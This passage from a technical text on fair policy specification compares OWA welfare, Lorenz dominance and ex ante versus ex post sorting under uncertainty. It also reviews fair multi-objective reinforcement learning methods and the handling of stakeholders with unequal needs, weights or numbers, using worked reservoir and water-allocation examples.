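Siddique and colleagues tested three versions: a basic one, one with memory, and one with memory and randomised actions. The tasks were managing sea otters and the abalone they eat (two objectives), gathering resources on a grid (three objectives) and advertising seven products. Their methods had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks. They also measured hypervolume, the volume of utility space that a set of policies Pareto-dominates. In resource gathering, the randomised version reached 24.4, compared with 17.5 for the best baseline. In advertising, the scores were 10.62 and 10.55, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 2.

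Michailidis and colleagues learn a whole set of Lorenz-undominated policies without weights. Their Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN) receives the current state, a desired utility vector and the time available, and outputs a probability for each action. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Pick an undominated utility vector from past episodes and raise it by a random amount.
2. Run the network with that vector as its goal, and store the episode.
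3. Discard stored episodes that lie far from the Lorenz-undominated ones or too close to many others.
4. Train the network to imitate the episodes that remain.

An older method, the Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), works the same way but measures distance from the Pareto-undominated episodes. Even Lorenz dominance can retain vectors such as (8, 0), so Michailidis and colleagues also tried measuring distance from a single reference point. LCN-Mean uses the average of the undominated vectors as that point, while LCN-Redist takes the vector with the highest total and divides that total equally.

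The task is to draw one new transport line across a city, cell by cell. Xi'an has 841 cells, and a line takes 20 steps. Amsterdam has 1,645 cells, and a line takes 10 steps. Travel demand is taken from the movements of 25 million mobile phones in Xi'an and estimated from a formula in Amsterdam. Michailidis and colleagues sorted the cells into 2 to 10 equal groups by house price, and each group's utility is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. Each method trained for 30,000 steps, with five repetitions. These are some of the results for Xi'an, normalised so that higher is better.

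| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN | Sen welfare, LCN-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Sen welfare is the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. It ranks policies as the S-Gini with δ = 2 does, so it respects Lorenz dominance, and one would expect LCN to do well on it. In Amsterdam with ten groups, LCN scored 0.62 and PCN scored 0.22. The hypervolume results are more surprising. Hypervolume rewards a wide spread of Pareto-undominated policies, which is what PCN looks for, yet LCN overtook PCN at five groups and PCN had collapsed by ten. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth of the Pareto-undominated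 set, which gives PCN too many different examples to imitate.

A third method, GPI-LS, which trains on many fixed weighted sums, scored between 0.20 and 0.26 on Sen welfare in Xi'an. It became too slow beyond six groups. Earlier tests of GPI-LS on large problems used more than 200,000 steps, so its low scores here may partly reflect the short training.

Although the paper's title refers to fairness guarantees, its theorem is about how the undominated sets change with the parameter λ, and there is no proof that a trained network reaches any of those sets. The network's results can still be checked after training. In the transport task, moves are deterministic and every line starts from the same cell, so if the network always takes its most probable action, a single run gives the exact utility of each group. Given the demand data, the sorted guarantees for that line are then as firm as those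 from a linear program. Proving that no other line dominates it also requires an upper bound on what every line could achieve.

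## Sorting before or after chance is resolved

The linear programs for randomised policies average each district's utility over the possible outcomes and then sort the averages. A specification could instead sort the utilities within each outcome, score them, and average the scores. The two procedures can choose different policies.

Suppose the reservoir operator tosses a fair coin between policy A, which gives the districts (9, 2, 6, 5), and its mirror image, which gives (2, 9, 5, 6). Every district's expected utility is 5.5, so with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 the expected utilities score 5.5. But however the coin lands, the sorted utilities are 2, 5, 6 and 9, which score 4.4. Policy C scores 4.9 without a coin. The operator should therefore toss the coin if the specification sorts expected utilities, and run C if it sorts the utilities after the toss.

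Economists call sorting expected utilities the ex ante approach and sorting outcomes the ex post approach. For a random utility vector u, the scores are

ex ante: OWA(E[u])

ex post: E[OWA(u)],

where E is the average over chance. If the weights never rise from one rank to the next, the ex post score cannot be the higher one. As in the certificate for the reservoir lottery, an OWA never exceeds the weighted sum under any fixed assignment of its weights to districts. Under the assignment that produces the ex ante score, that sum averages exactly the ex ante score. The two scores are equal if the districts keep the same order in every outcome.

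Timing also affects Lorenz dominance. If we sort ex ante, the coin's expected utilities have running totals of 5.5, 11, 16.5 and 22, which are all higher than C's 4, 9, 15 and 21, so the coin dominates C and eliminates it. If we sort ex post, neither dominates the other.

Such reversals can also arise without a deliberate lottery. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, describe a country with two equal sectors where everyone earns $1,000 a month. If the country opened to trade, people in one sector would still earn $1,000, while those in the other would earn $1,500 or $600, depending on foreign demand. If both levels of demand are equally likely and the weights are 0.75 for the worse-off sector and 0.25 for the better-off one, trade scores 1,012.5 ex ante and 912.5 ex post, compared with 1,000 for no trade.

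### Whether equal chances have value

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair chance matters in itself. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents Diamond's case with a prize worth 4. The prize can go to Ann, or a coin toss can decide between Ann and Bob. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so the ex post scores are equal. Diamond preferred the coin toss. Ex ante sorting also ranks the coin toss higher, because it changes the expected utilities from (4, 0) to (2, 2).

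Fleurbaey replies that if the coin toss makes the result better, the utilities are incomplete. The philosopher John Broome has argued that having had a fair chance can count as part of a person's utility. If a fair draw were worth f points to each district, the reservoir coin would score 4.4 + f ex post and would beat C only if f were above 0.5. The dispute would then be about how much a fair chance is worth, which someone would still have to measure.

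The main objection to ex ante sorting is Nebel's point that it can rank a policy higher even when its every outcome is worse. For example, it ranks the coin above C, although C scores higher however the coin lands. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will benefit either the high or the low latitudes and harm the other, leaving a much worse distribution either way. If nobody's expected utility falls, ex ante sorting treats the change as harmless.

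Sorting outcomes first can reject a policy that everyone prefers, as it did with Cat and Dan. All four districts expect more from the coin than from a policy that gives each of them 5, but the coin's ex post score is only 4.4. Fleurbaey answers that they agree only because they don't know who will lose. Once the coin has landed, one district has 2 and would rather have had 5. He gives that informed preference priority over a unanimous preference based on ignorance. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006), which he cites as advocating the ex post approach, describes the choice of timing as a neglected problem for any view that judges policy by well-being alone.

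Every ranking that is averse to inequality faces at least one of these two objections. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a ranking maximises an expected social score and respects everyone's expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of those utilities.

### Shared risks and single victims

The two approaches also differ when a risk affects everyone together. Suppose each district has a utility of 10 with a working water supply and 0 without one. Under each hazard in this table, one district loses its supply on average.

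| Hazard | Ex ante | Ex post | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fail together, with probability 1/4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Each fails independently, with probability 1/4 | 7.5 | 6.38 | 6.94 |
| Exactly one fails, chosen at random | 7.5 | 6 | 6.75 |
| District 1 always fails | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ex ante sorting cannot distinguish a shared failure from a single random victim, and ex post sorting cannot distinguish a random victim from one chosen in advance. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler used a two-person version of these cases in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) to argue for considering both ex ante and ex post inequality. They proposed a weighted average of the two scores, which ranks the shared failure above the random victim and the random victim above the one chosen in advance. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic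 allocations*, accommodate the same two preferences by adding a term for how people's outcomes correlate.

In the coin example, the mixture ranks the coin above C if the ex ante score has more than 5/11 of the weight. With equal weight on the ex ante and ex post scores, the coin scores 4.95 and C scores 4.9, so the operator tosses the coin even though C would be better whichever way the coin landed. Fleurbaey objects that the mixture combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

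Gajdos and Maurin proved that, under their axioms, the overall score must lie strictly between the ex ante and ex post scores whenever those differ. The key assumption is their dominance axiom, under which one policy is better than another if it is at least as good in every outcome and for every person's prospects, and strictly better in at least one of these. A policy that gives every district 4.4 for certain scores the same as the coin in each outcome, but every district expects more from the coin, so the axiom implies that the coin is better. Fleurbaey requires a tie, because knowing how the coin would land would give no reason to prefer either policy.

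Many people would rank the hazards differently from all these methods, because they think a disaster that strikes everyone is worse than a certain loss to one person. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, who should be on the list of stakeholders anyway. Ex ante sorting gives no reason to avoid a total failure, and ex post sorting makes it the most acceptable of the four hazards, so an operator who still wants to avoid it needs a separate limit on its probability, such as a societal risk curve.

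### Averaging the right kind of score

Fleurbaey's own proposal is ex post, but it restricts which scores the specification may average. Suppose everyone will get 9 or everyone will get 0, with equal probability, and the alternative is 4 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expected 4.5 and leaves everyone equal whatever happens. But it ranks below the certain 4 if the specification averages the sum of square roots, because √9 and √0 average 1.5 per person and √4 is 2. The square root was meant to express aversion to inequality, but here it adds an aversion to risk that none of these people have.

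To avoid this, Fleurbaey converts each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, the utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and averages those. The equivalents of the two outcomes are 9 and 0, so the gamble scores 4.5 and is ranked higher. An OWA's weights sum to 1, so it gives a score of x when everyone has x. Its score is therefore already the equally distributed equivalent and needs no conversion.

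He also proved that rankings by average OWA score, with positive weights, are the only continuous and anonymous rankings that meet two further conditions. A policy must not rank above another if all its outcomes are worse, and the ranking must depend only on people's expected utilities whenever nobody changes rank between outcomes. The second condition plays the same role as comonotonic independence did for settled utilities.

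Under these rankings, the utility of people unaffected by a risk can change whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose Ann can exchange a certain utility of 2 for an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2, while Bob has 2 in any case. With weights of 0.75 on the lower utility and 0.25 on the higher, the gamble lowers the average score from 2 to 1.6. If Bob had 5, it would raise the score from 2.75 to 2.9. Bob could even belong to a past generation, whose utility no longer varies. Fleurbaey proved that anyone who rejects this influence, and keeps the condition about worse outcomes, must give up all aversion to inequality. He finds the influence tolerable. It discourages later generations from taking risks only when bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar principles of sustainability.

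### Plans that look wrong later

Planning methods usually work backwards, finding the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. This method, called Bellman recursion, works when a plan's value is a sum of rewards. The OWA of expected totals is not such a sum, because the weight on one district's reward depends on what everyone receives under the whole plan.

A two-step example shows the problem. Rain falls on the eastern or the western district, with equal probability. The system can then leave all the water where it fell, which gives that district 10 and the other 0, or pump it to both, which wastes some and gives each 4. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

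| Plan | Expected utilities | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pump | (5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pump only after rain in the west | (7, 2) | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Always pump | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Never pumping has the best ex ante score, 5. Once rain has fallen in the east, however, pumping gives (4, 4), which scores 4, while not pumping gives (10, 0), which scores 2.5. Decision theorists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency. A system that reconsiders after the rain will always pump, so its ex ante score will be 4 instead of 5.

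Critics of ex ante sorting have argued that it would always recommend tossing another coin before handing over a prize, because another toss restores equal chances. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that expected utilities should be calculated only once, at the relevant time. In the example, the rain already gave both districts an equal chance, so the system should keep to its plan. The occupancy-measure program does this by choosing the whole plan at once.

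*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) gives an example of the same inconsistency without any chance events. The best plan from the first state is no longer best from the second, because the calculation no longer includes rewards already received. Keeping a record of those rewards fixes this example but not the rain example, where nobody has received anything when the system has to choose. The inconsistency also disappears if the specification uses long-run average rewards and the process can always return to any state that matters in the long run, because the best achievable averages then don't depend on the current state.

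In the rain example, ex post sorting favours pumping both before and after the rain, so it is consistent. The average of final scores is an ordinary expectation, so the usual recursion works as long as the state includes each stakeholder's total so far.

Some learning algorithms maximise the ex post score when their designers want the ex ante one. The 2020 paper acknowledges this about its adaptation of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of each action, and defends it because the ex post score is a lower bound on the ex ante score. *FairDICE* (2025) describes other methods as maximising a lower bound too. But maximising a lower bound can select the wrong policy. C scores 4.9 on both measures, while the coin scores 4.4 ex post and 5.5 ex ante, so maximising the ex post score selects C over the coin even though the coin has the higher ex ante score.

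### Steering a policy after training

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to make an already trained policy fairer without retraining it. The original policy maximises the total reward and stays fixed. A second network, QFair, takes the current state and each stakeholder's total so far, and estimates how much each action will eventually add to the sorted score. The system then multiplies the original probability of each action by

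exp(λ × QFair's estimate)

and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When λ is 0, the policy doesn't change. A larger λ gives fairness more influence, but the formula cannot introduce an action that the original policy never takes.

QFair learns from episodes of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. Its reward at each step is the change in the OWA of the running totals. If two stakeholders have (10, 2) so far and the weights are 0.75 for the lower total and 0.25 for the higher, another point adds 0.75 if it goes to the second stakeholder and 0.25 if it goes to the first. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the OWA of the final totals, which is the objective for the whole episode.

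This sum is the ex post score. The paper states its goal as the ex ante score and criticises earlier work for averaging scores, but its central theorem treats the ex ante and ex post scores as equivalent. The rain example is a counterexample because QFair's rewards favour pumping, 4 to 2.5, although never pumping has the higher ex ante score. The experiments measure welfare ex ante, by averaging the reward vectors of 100 episodes before sorting.

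With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the method reduced inequality in all three test tasks. Inequality is the coefficient of variation, which is close to 1 here when one objective gets nearly everything. The tasks are conserving species, collecting three kinds of resource in a maze of four rooms, and harvesting four crops. In the species conservation task, the method also produced the highest minimum populations.

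| Task and method | Total | Lowest objective | Highest objective | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 | 0.87 |
| Four rooms, steered | 296 | 0.22 | 208 | 0.64 |
| Four rooms, trained on the OWA | 280 | 57 | 146 | 0.29 |
| Harvest, original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Harvest, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 0.88 |
| Harvest, trained on the OWA | 483 | 52 | 203 | 0.28 |

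Steering raised the total in both tasks, but the gains went to objectives in the middle and, in the harvest task, also to the highest one. The worst-off objective still got almost nothing, probably because the original policy rarely collects the neglected resources, so QFair has few examples of collecting them. With PPO, training on the OWA from the start helped the worst-off objective far more than steering did, but this approach was not reliable. With another algorithm, A2C, it left inequality in the harvest task at 1.00, while steering reduced inequality to 0.92.

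### What the specification has to state

A specification that only requires the system to maximise the OWA of the districts' utilities doesn't settle the choice between the coin and C. It also has to specify whether utilities are sorted before or after averaging over chance, and the order may differ between sources of uncertainty.

Uncertainty about fixed facts is a poor reason to treat people as equal. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether district 1 or district 2 is at the dry end of a pipe, so that a policy is equally likely to give (9, 2, 6, 5) or (2, 9, 5, 6). The policy scores 5.5 ex ante, because every district's expected utility is 5.5. If a survey then shows which district is at the dry end, the score falls to 4.4, although nobody's water supply has changed. Sorting separately within each possible world model prevents ignorance from raising the score.

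The specification must also define the period over which it adds up utilities. If the operator alternates between A and its mirror image every year, each district averages 5.5 over two years without any chance involved. Sorting the two-year averages gives a score of 5.5, while sorting each year separately gives 4.4. With an independent coin toss each year for ten years, sorting the ten-year averages gives an expected score of 5.23, which is above C's 4.9. Longer periods therefore make much of the dispute irrelevant, provided that a good year compensates a district for a bad one, which it does not if the bad year did permanent damage. Sorting each year separately avoids that assumption, but it gives the same score of 4.4 to running A every year, even though district 2 then always comes last.

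These choices affect what a verifier has to prove. Lower bounds on each district's expected utility guarantee an ex ante score but, as the coin shows, not an ex post one. Proving an ex post guarantee exactly generally requires tracking the running totals in the state. If each of four districts can have a whole-number total from 0 to 100, this can multiply the number of states by more than 100 million.

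## Stakeholders with unequal stakes, needs or numbers

Under anonymity, the four reservoir districts are interchangeable, even if one has more at stake, greater needs or more residents. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity suits AI systems. Some people may deserve more consideration because a system affects them more, and anonymity rules out giving it to them. A system can also satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone's preferences equally.

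Their axiom applies to the preferences people submit to a system, whereas sorted comparison applies anonymity to the utilities people end up with. Anonymity over utilities also allows an equally empty ranking, in which all policies are equally good. Pareto dominance excludes that ranking by placing a policy that helps someone and harms nobody above the alternative. Unequal effects are a more serious problem than this empty ranking.

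### Stakes and utility

A welfarist, who ranks policies only by the utilities they produce, can reply that a larger stake already shows up as a larger change in utility. In the reservoir example, district 1 can shift the total by up to 8 points and district 4 by only 2, although neither has special weight.

The reply works if the utilities share a common scale and each entry stands for the same number of people. It fails after range normalisation, which discards differences in stakes. Multiplying each normalised utility by the district's original range restores those differences. This gives uᵢ − minᵢ, whose sum ranks policies in the same order as their original totals, so A wins instead of D. But applying the same multipliers to utilities that are already on a common scale counts each stake twice. With weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the four districts, A's lead over C in average utility grows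 from 0.25 to 0.7.

Votes don't show how much each voter has at stake, so political theorists have proposed weighting them by stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. They accept equal votes in general elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly comparable. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, contrast setting proportional weights separately for each decision with Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Someone heavily affected by many decisions would have more total power than others under the first rule but not under the second.

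Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also exclude people with no stake. In an OWA, this would stop those people from changing the result, though a person with a tiny stake could still change it.

Legal duties can defeat the welfarist reply even when utilities are on a perfect common scale. If the law guarantees a hospital its water supply, the operator owes it that water whether or not a cut would hurt it more than anyone else. The economist Hervé Moulin uses the term "exogenous rights" for principles of allocation that have nothing to do with how people consume the resource. A specification can enforce such a right as a separate limit. Inflating the hospital's utility would not enforce it, because the hospital would then count as well off and move to a rank with less weight.

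### Giving each stakeholder a width

We can draw a sorted vector as a row of bars of equal width, with the lowest bar on the left. The specification can make a stakeholder more important by widening that stakeholder's bar without changing its height. Ogryczak, Hurkala and Śliwiński's *Importance weighted max-min fairness and related compensatory models for network resource allocation* treats the width as repetition, so a service with twice the importance counts as two identical services.

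If the widths sum to 1, the weighted Lorenz curve at a point q between 0 and 1 is the area under the bars from 0 to q. One policy dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher for at least one q.

A weighted OWA also needs a rule for dividing the rank weights among bars of different widths. Let W(q) be the total rank weight up to point q. With weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, W rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 at successive quarters, in straight lines between them. A stakeholder whose bar runs from q to q + p gets the weight

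W(q + p) − W(q).

Suppose district 1 has four times as many residents as each of the others, so its width is 4/7 and theirs are 1/7 each. Policy A then has these weights.

| | District 2 | District 4 | District 3 | District 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Width | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| Weight | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.171 | 0.386 |

A's score rises from 4.4 to 6.03, while C's stays at 4.9, so A now wins. The Nash product also switches from C to A if district 1's gain enters it four times. C leads by 720 to 540 when each district's gain enters once, but A leads by 393,660 to 90,000 when district 1's gain is repeated. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of weighted Nash solution for groups.

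Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023), in *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, adapted learning algorithms to the weighted OWA so that service providers could give higher-paying customers priority. Their example has rank weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and three users with widths of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The vectors (10, 5, 15) and (10, 15, 5) both score 9.17, because they differ only by a swap between equally important users. Swapping the first two entries of (10, 5, 15) gives (5, 10, 15), which scores only 6.25.

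Widths thus preserve anonymity among stakeholders of equal importance, but somebody has to set them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could do so, since developers might otherwise use technical arguments to override the public. Many methods avoid this choice by assuming that all users are equally important. For instance, the two 2026 papers on learning and steering fair policies both require their welfare functions to be impartial.

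### Ordering groups by need

Widths do not solve the problem when the entries measure a resource instead of utility. Twenty litres of water may be plenty for one household and far too little for one with a patient on home dialysis. In *Inequity averse optimisation in operational research*, Karsu and Morton (2015) give the example of a department head who has a budget to divide among PhD students and can pay them all the same or pay more to those with greater needs. About two-thirds of the articles they review avoid that choice by treating recipients as indistinguishable.

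In 1987, Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed sequential generalized Lorenz dominance, a test that requires only an ordering of groups by need. It first compares the policies' running totals within the neediest group. It then pools the two neediest groups, sorts their members together and compares again, adding the next neediest group at each stage until it includes everyone. One policy dominates another if its running totals are all at least as high at every stage and at least one is higher.

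The following invented plans divide 24 units of water among two high-need and two low-need households.

| Plan | High need | Low need | Running totals, high need | Running totals, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8 | 4, 8 | 4, 12 | 4, 8, 16, 24 |
| 2 | 5, 9 | 3, 7 | 5, 14 | 3, 8, 15, 24 |
| 3 | 6, 8 | 4, 6 | 6, 14 | 4, 10, 16, 24 |

Plan 3 dominates both others. It is plan 1 with two units moved from a low-need household with 8 to a high-need household with 4, so the recipient is both poorer and needier. Plans 1 and 2 are incomparable because plan 2 is ahead among the high-need households and plan 1 is ahead overall. An ordinary Lorenz comparison of the four amounts would rank plan 1 above plan 2.

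The sequential test gives the verdicts on which a whole family of welfare functions agrees. These functions add up a score for each household, with four restrictions:

- extra water never lowers the score;
- extra water matters less the more a household already has;
- at any given amount, extra water matters at least as much to a needier household;
- that advantage never grows as the amount rises.

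An equivalence scale requires more precise information. It divides each household's amount by a factor for its needs, and one can then sort the results. In Udo Ebert's version, a household's factor is also its width. If high-need households need no more water than others, their factor is 1 and plan 1 dominates plan 2. If they need twice as much, their factor is 2 and plan 2 dominates. Plan 1 then gives them the equivalent of 2 and 4 units, while plan 2 gives them 2.5 and 4.5. Plan 1 dominates for factors up to 1.125 and plan 2 for factors of at least 4/3. Between those values, neither plan dominates.

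The choice of scale is controversial. *Welfare Comparisons With Bounded Equivalence Scales* (Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy, 2001) cites a list of 34 scales for household incomes. The sequential test does not require choosing one. *Welfare Comparisons: Sequential Procedures for Heterogeneous Populations* shows that the test's results hold for equivalent incomes whichever scale is used.

Fleurbaey and colleagues object that this caution goes too far. To pass the test, a ranking must hold even for a welfare function that gives a couple the same priority as a single person with a tenth of the couple's income. They would instead let experts set bounds, for example that a couple needs between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much as a single person. They would then keep the comparisons that hold for every scale within those bounds. In the water example, bounds of 1.4 and 1.7 would be enough to rank plan 2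 above plan 1.

One distribution can dominate another at both ends of the interval but not in between. Fleurbaey and colleagues construct a case with 20 households in which this happens, with dominance at factors of 1.2 and 1.7 but not at 1.4. With ten groups, trying ten values for each factor would take a billion comparisons, or over 30 years at one per second. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that works through the groups one at a time.

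Rank weights can also vary with need. Palmisano and Petrillo (2021), in *A general rank-dependent approach for distributional comparisons*, sort people within each needs group and give a needier group at least as much weight as a less needy one at every percentile. This is awkward when the needier group is well supplied. If two high-need households have 8 and 9 and two low-need households have 2 and 3, the household with 8 gets at least as much weight as the household with 2, because each is the lowest in its group.

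### How many comparisons survive

These repairs still allow swaps among stakeholders with the same width or the same needs, but anonymity settles fewer comparisons between policies when swaps are limited to such classes. In the strictest case, the specification allows no comparison between classes, so one policy ranks at least as high as another only if its utilities are at least as high at every rank within every class.

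For independent random utilities, the chance that a given policy rank-dominates the other in a class of size m is 1/(m + 1). Multiplying these chances across classes, then doubling because either policy could dominate, gives the following figures for 100 stakeholders.

| Classes | Chance of ranking two random policies |
|---|---|
| One class of 100 | 0.020 |
| Two classes of 50 | 0.00077 |
| Ten classes of 10 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
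| 100 classes of 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The last row is Pareto dominance. Even a division into two classes removes about 96 per cent of the rankings.

Sequential dominance is less restrictive, because a gain for a needier group can make up for a loss to a less needy one. Plan 3 dominates plan 1 even though it gives the low-need households less. But the final stage of the test is an ordinary Lorenz comparison of all the amounts. If the groups stay the same size, the sequential test can therefore break ties but cannot rank plans that are incomparable under Lorenz dominance.

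Nakamura (2017), in *Sequential Comparisons of Generalized Lorenz Curves for Different Demographics*, shows the loss in data on about 8,000 Italian households in each of 2006 and 2012. When incomes are divided by the square root of household size, the 2006 distribution dominates the 2012 one. It also dominates under a sequential test with two groups, households of five or more people and all others. With five groups by household size, the curves cross at the intermediate stages, so the test cannot rank the two years.

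Using widths loses fewer comparisons between policies. A weighted OWA ranks every pair of policies except ties, just as an unweighted one does. Under weighted rank dominance with two stakeholders, giving one twice the width of the other lowers the chance of ranking two random policies from 67 to 58 per cent. The chance under Pareto dominance is 50 per cent.

### Duplicate entries and group size

Adding copies of an existing stakeholder can change the result of an OWA. With weights proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1, C beats A by 4.9 to 4.4. Suppose district 1 registers three more times and the weights become proportional to 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then A beats C by about 5.86 to 4.86, which raises district 1's utility from 5 to 9.

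Duplicate registrations can also change Lorenz dominance. C Lorenz-dominates D, but if district 3 registers twice, C's sorted vector becomes (4, 4, 5, 6, 6) and D's becomes (3, 4, 6, 8, 8). D now has the higher total, so C no longer Lorenz-dominates it. Duplicates cannot affect Pareto dominance, because a copy has the same preference as the original.

Fixed widths remove this incentive. If district 1's four registrations share its original width of 1/4, the weighted OWA still gives 4.9 for C and 4.4 for A. Ogryczak and colleagues state more generally that splitting a service in two leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. The operator still has to verify that the four registrations belong to one district, because a registration mistaken for a new district would add extra width.

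A list of stakeholders drawn up in good faith can be just as unbalanced. Bachmann and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps secondary school pupils choose university courses. Its ten stakeholders are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions. If all ten count equally, the institutions take up 80 per cent of the Lorenz curve's width and the parents' associations 10 per cent.

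For groups of different sizes, the specification must state whether anonymity applies to groups or to their members. If it applies to residents, each district's width should be proportional to its population. A single entry per district hides inequality within the district. District 1's utility of 9 could be an average of 10 for half of its residents and 8 for the rest. Replacing residents' utilities with their average is equivalent to a series of transfers, so it can raise an OWA with falling weights but never lower it. Using one entry per district may therefore make a policy look fairer than it is.

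Dalton's population principle requires comparisons to stay the same when everyone, rather than just one district, is copied the same number of times. Generalized Lorenz dominance satisfies it if one plots running totals per head against shares of the population. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 do not satisfy it if they become 8, 7, and so on down to 1 when the population doubles. A and D tie on the original list, but when each district appears twice, D has a weighted sum of 155 and A has 154. The S-Gini weights satisfy the principle because they depend only on shares of the population. With δ = 2, A scores 4.125 and D 4.19 however many times the population is copied.

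### People who are not on the list

Leaving a stakeholder out can matter more than counting one twice. If the comparison leaves out district 2, A gives the others utilities of 5, 6 and 9, and C gives them 4, 5 and 6. A then rank-dominates C, although it gives district 2 a utility of only 2. The ten stakeholders in the chatbot example also leave out the pupils who ask the questions.

Under an OWA, joining the list can leave a person worse off. This violates the participation axiom that Bachmann and colleagues propose, which requires that nobody get a worse outcome by submitting preferences. Suppose two people could get (4, 4) or (2, 9), and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so (2, 9) wins by 4.33 to 4. A third person would have 0 under the first policy and 0.1 under the second. If this person joins and the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first policy wins by 1.6 to 1.56, so the operator switches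 to the policy that the third person likes less. This cannot happen with a plain sum, because adding a person's utilities always shifts the difference in totals toward the policy that person prefers.

Future generations cannot take part. Arrhenius (2015) lists their representation among the open questions for democratic theory in *Democracy for the 21th Century*. A specification can include entries for them in the utility vector, but the world model must then estimate their utilities, and the number of future people may depend on the policy.

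Comparisons per head give questionable answers when policies lead to different numbers of people. Suppose C⁺ has the same effects as C on the four districts but also allows a fifth, equally large district to develop, with a utility of 4. Per head, C generalized-Lorenz-dominates C⁺, although C⁺ makes nobody worse off. In 1984, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a critical level c, the utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Trannoy and Weymark developed dominance criteria based on this idea. To compare lists of different lengths, one can pad the shorter list with c's and then apply the ordinary Lorenz test. With c = 3, C becomes (3, 4, 5, 6, 6) and C⁺ dominates it, but with c = 5, C becomes (4, 5, 5, 6, 6) and dominates C⁺.

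If zero marks a life barely worth living, setting c at zero leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live well. A positive c avoids this, but then adding a life that is worth living but falls below c counts as making the outcome worse.

A policy can also change how many people are needy, for example by preventing kidney disease. Jenkins and Lambert (1993), in *Ranking Income Distributions When Needs Differ*, extended sequential dominance to such cases by assuming a maximum income at which needs no longer affect utility. Nakamura shows that the extended test amounts to adding imaginary households with that income wherever one list is shorter than the other. The result can therefore depend on an income that no real household has. In one of Nakamura's examples, where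 no household's income exceeds 15, the first distribution dominates the second if the assumed maximum is between 15 and 20, but neither dominates if it is above 20.

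## Harm to particular people and individual safety limits

Even when stakeholders have equal needs, numbers and stakes, a sorted comparison can favor a policy that seriously harms one of them. Suppose the reservoir's operator currently runs policy A, which gives the districts (9, 2, 6, 5), and is considering policy F, which would give them (2, 10, 5, 6). A's sorted vector is (2, 5, 6, 9) and F's is (2, 5, 6, 10), so F rank-dominates A. Anyone who accepts anonymity, Pareto dominance and transitivity must therefore approve the switch, even though district 1 would fall from 9 to 2.

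The sorted vectors show one rank rising by a point and no rank falling. They do not show that district 1 lost seven points, whether it agreed to the loss, or whether it had a contract for its water. If the vectors covered individual residents, they also would not show whether the people in the lowest ranks all belonged to one minority.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a familiar case from ethics in *Quantifying Harm*. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Let life have a utility of 1 and death 0. Leaving Billy alone gives the sorted vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and killing him for his organs gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Killing him is a rank improvement, so it ranks higher under leximin, every OWA with positive weights, and the plain sum.

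### Repeated losses

If we sort each round's utilities separately, we can't tell whether the same district keeps losing. Two rounds of (9, 2) look the same as a round of (9, 2) followed by one of (2, 9), although the districts' totals are (18, 4) in the first case and (11, 11) in the second.

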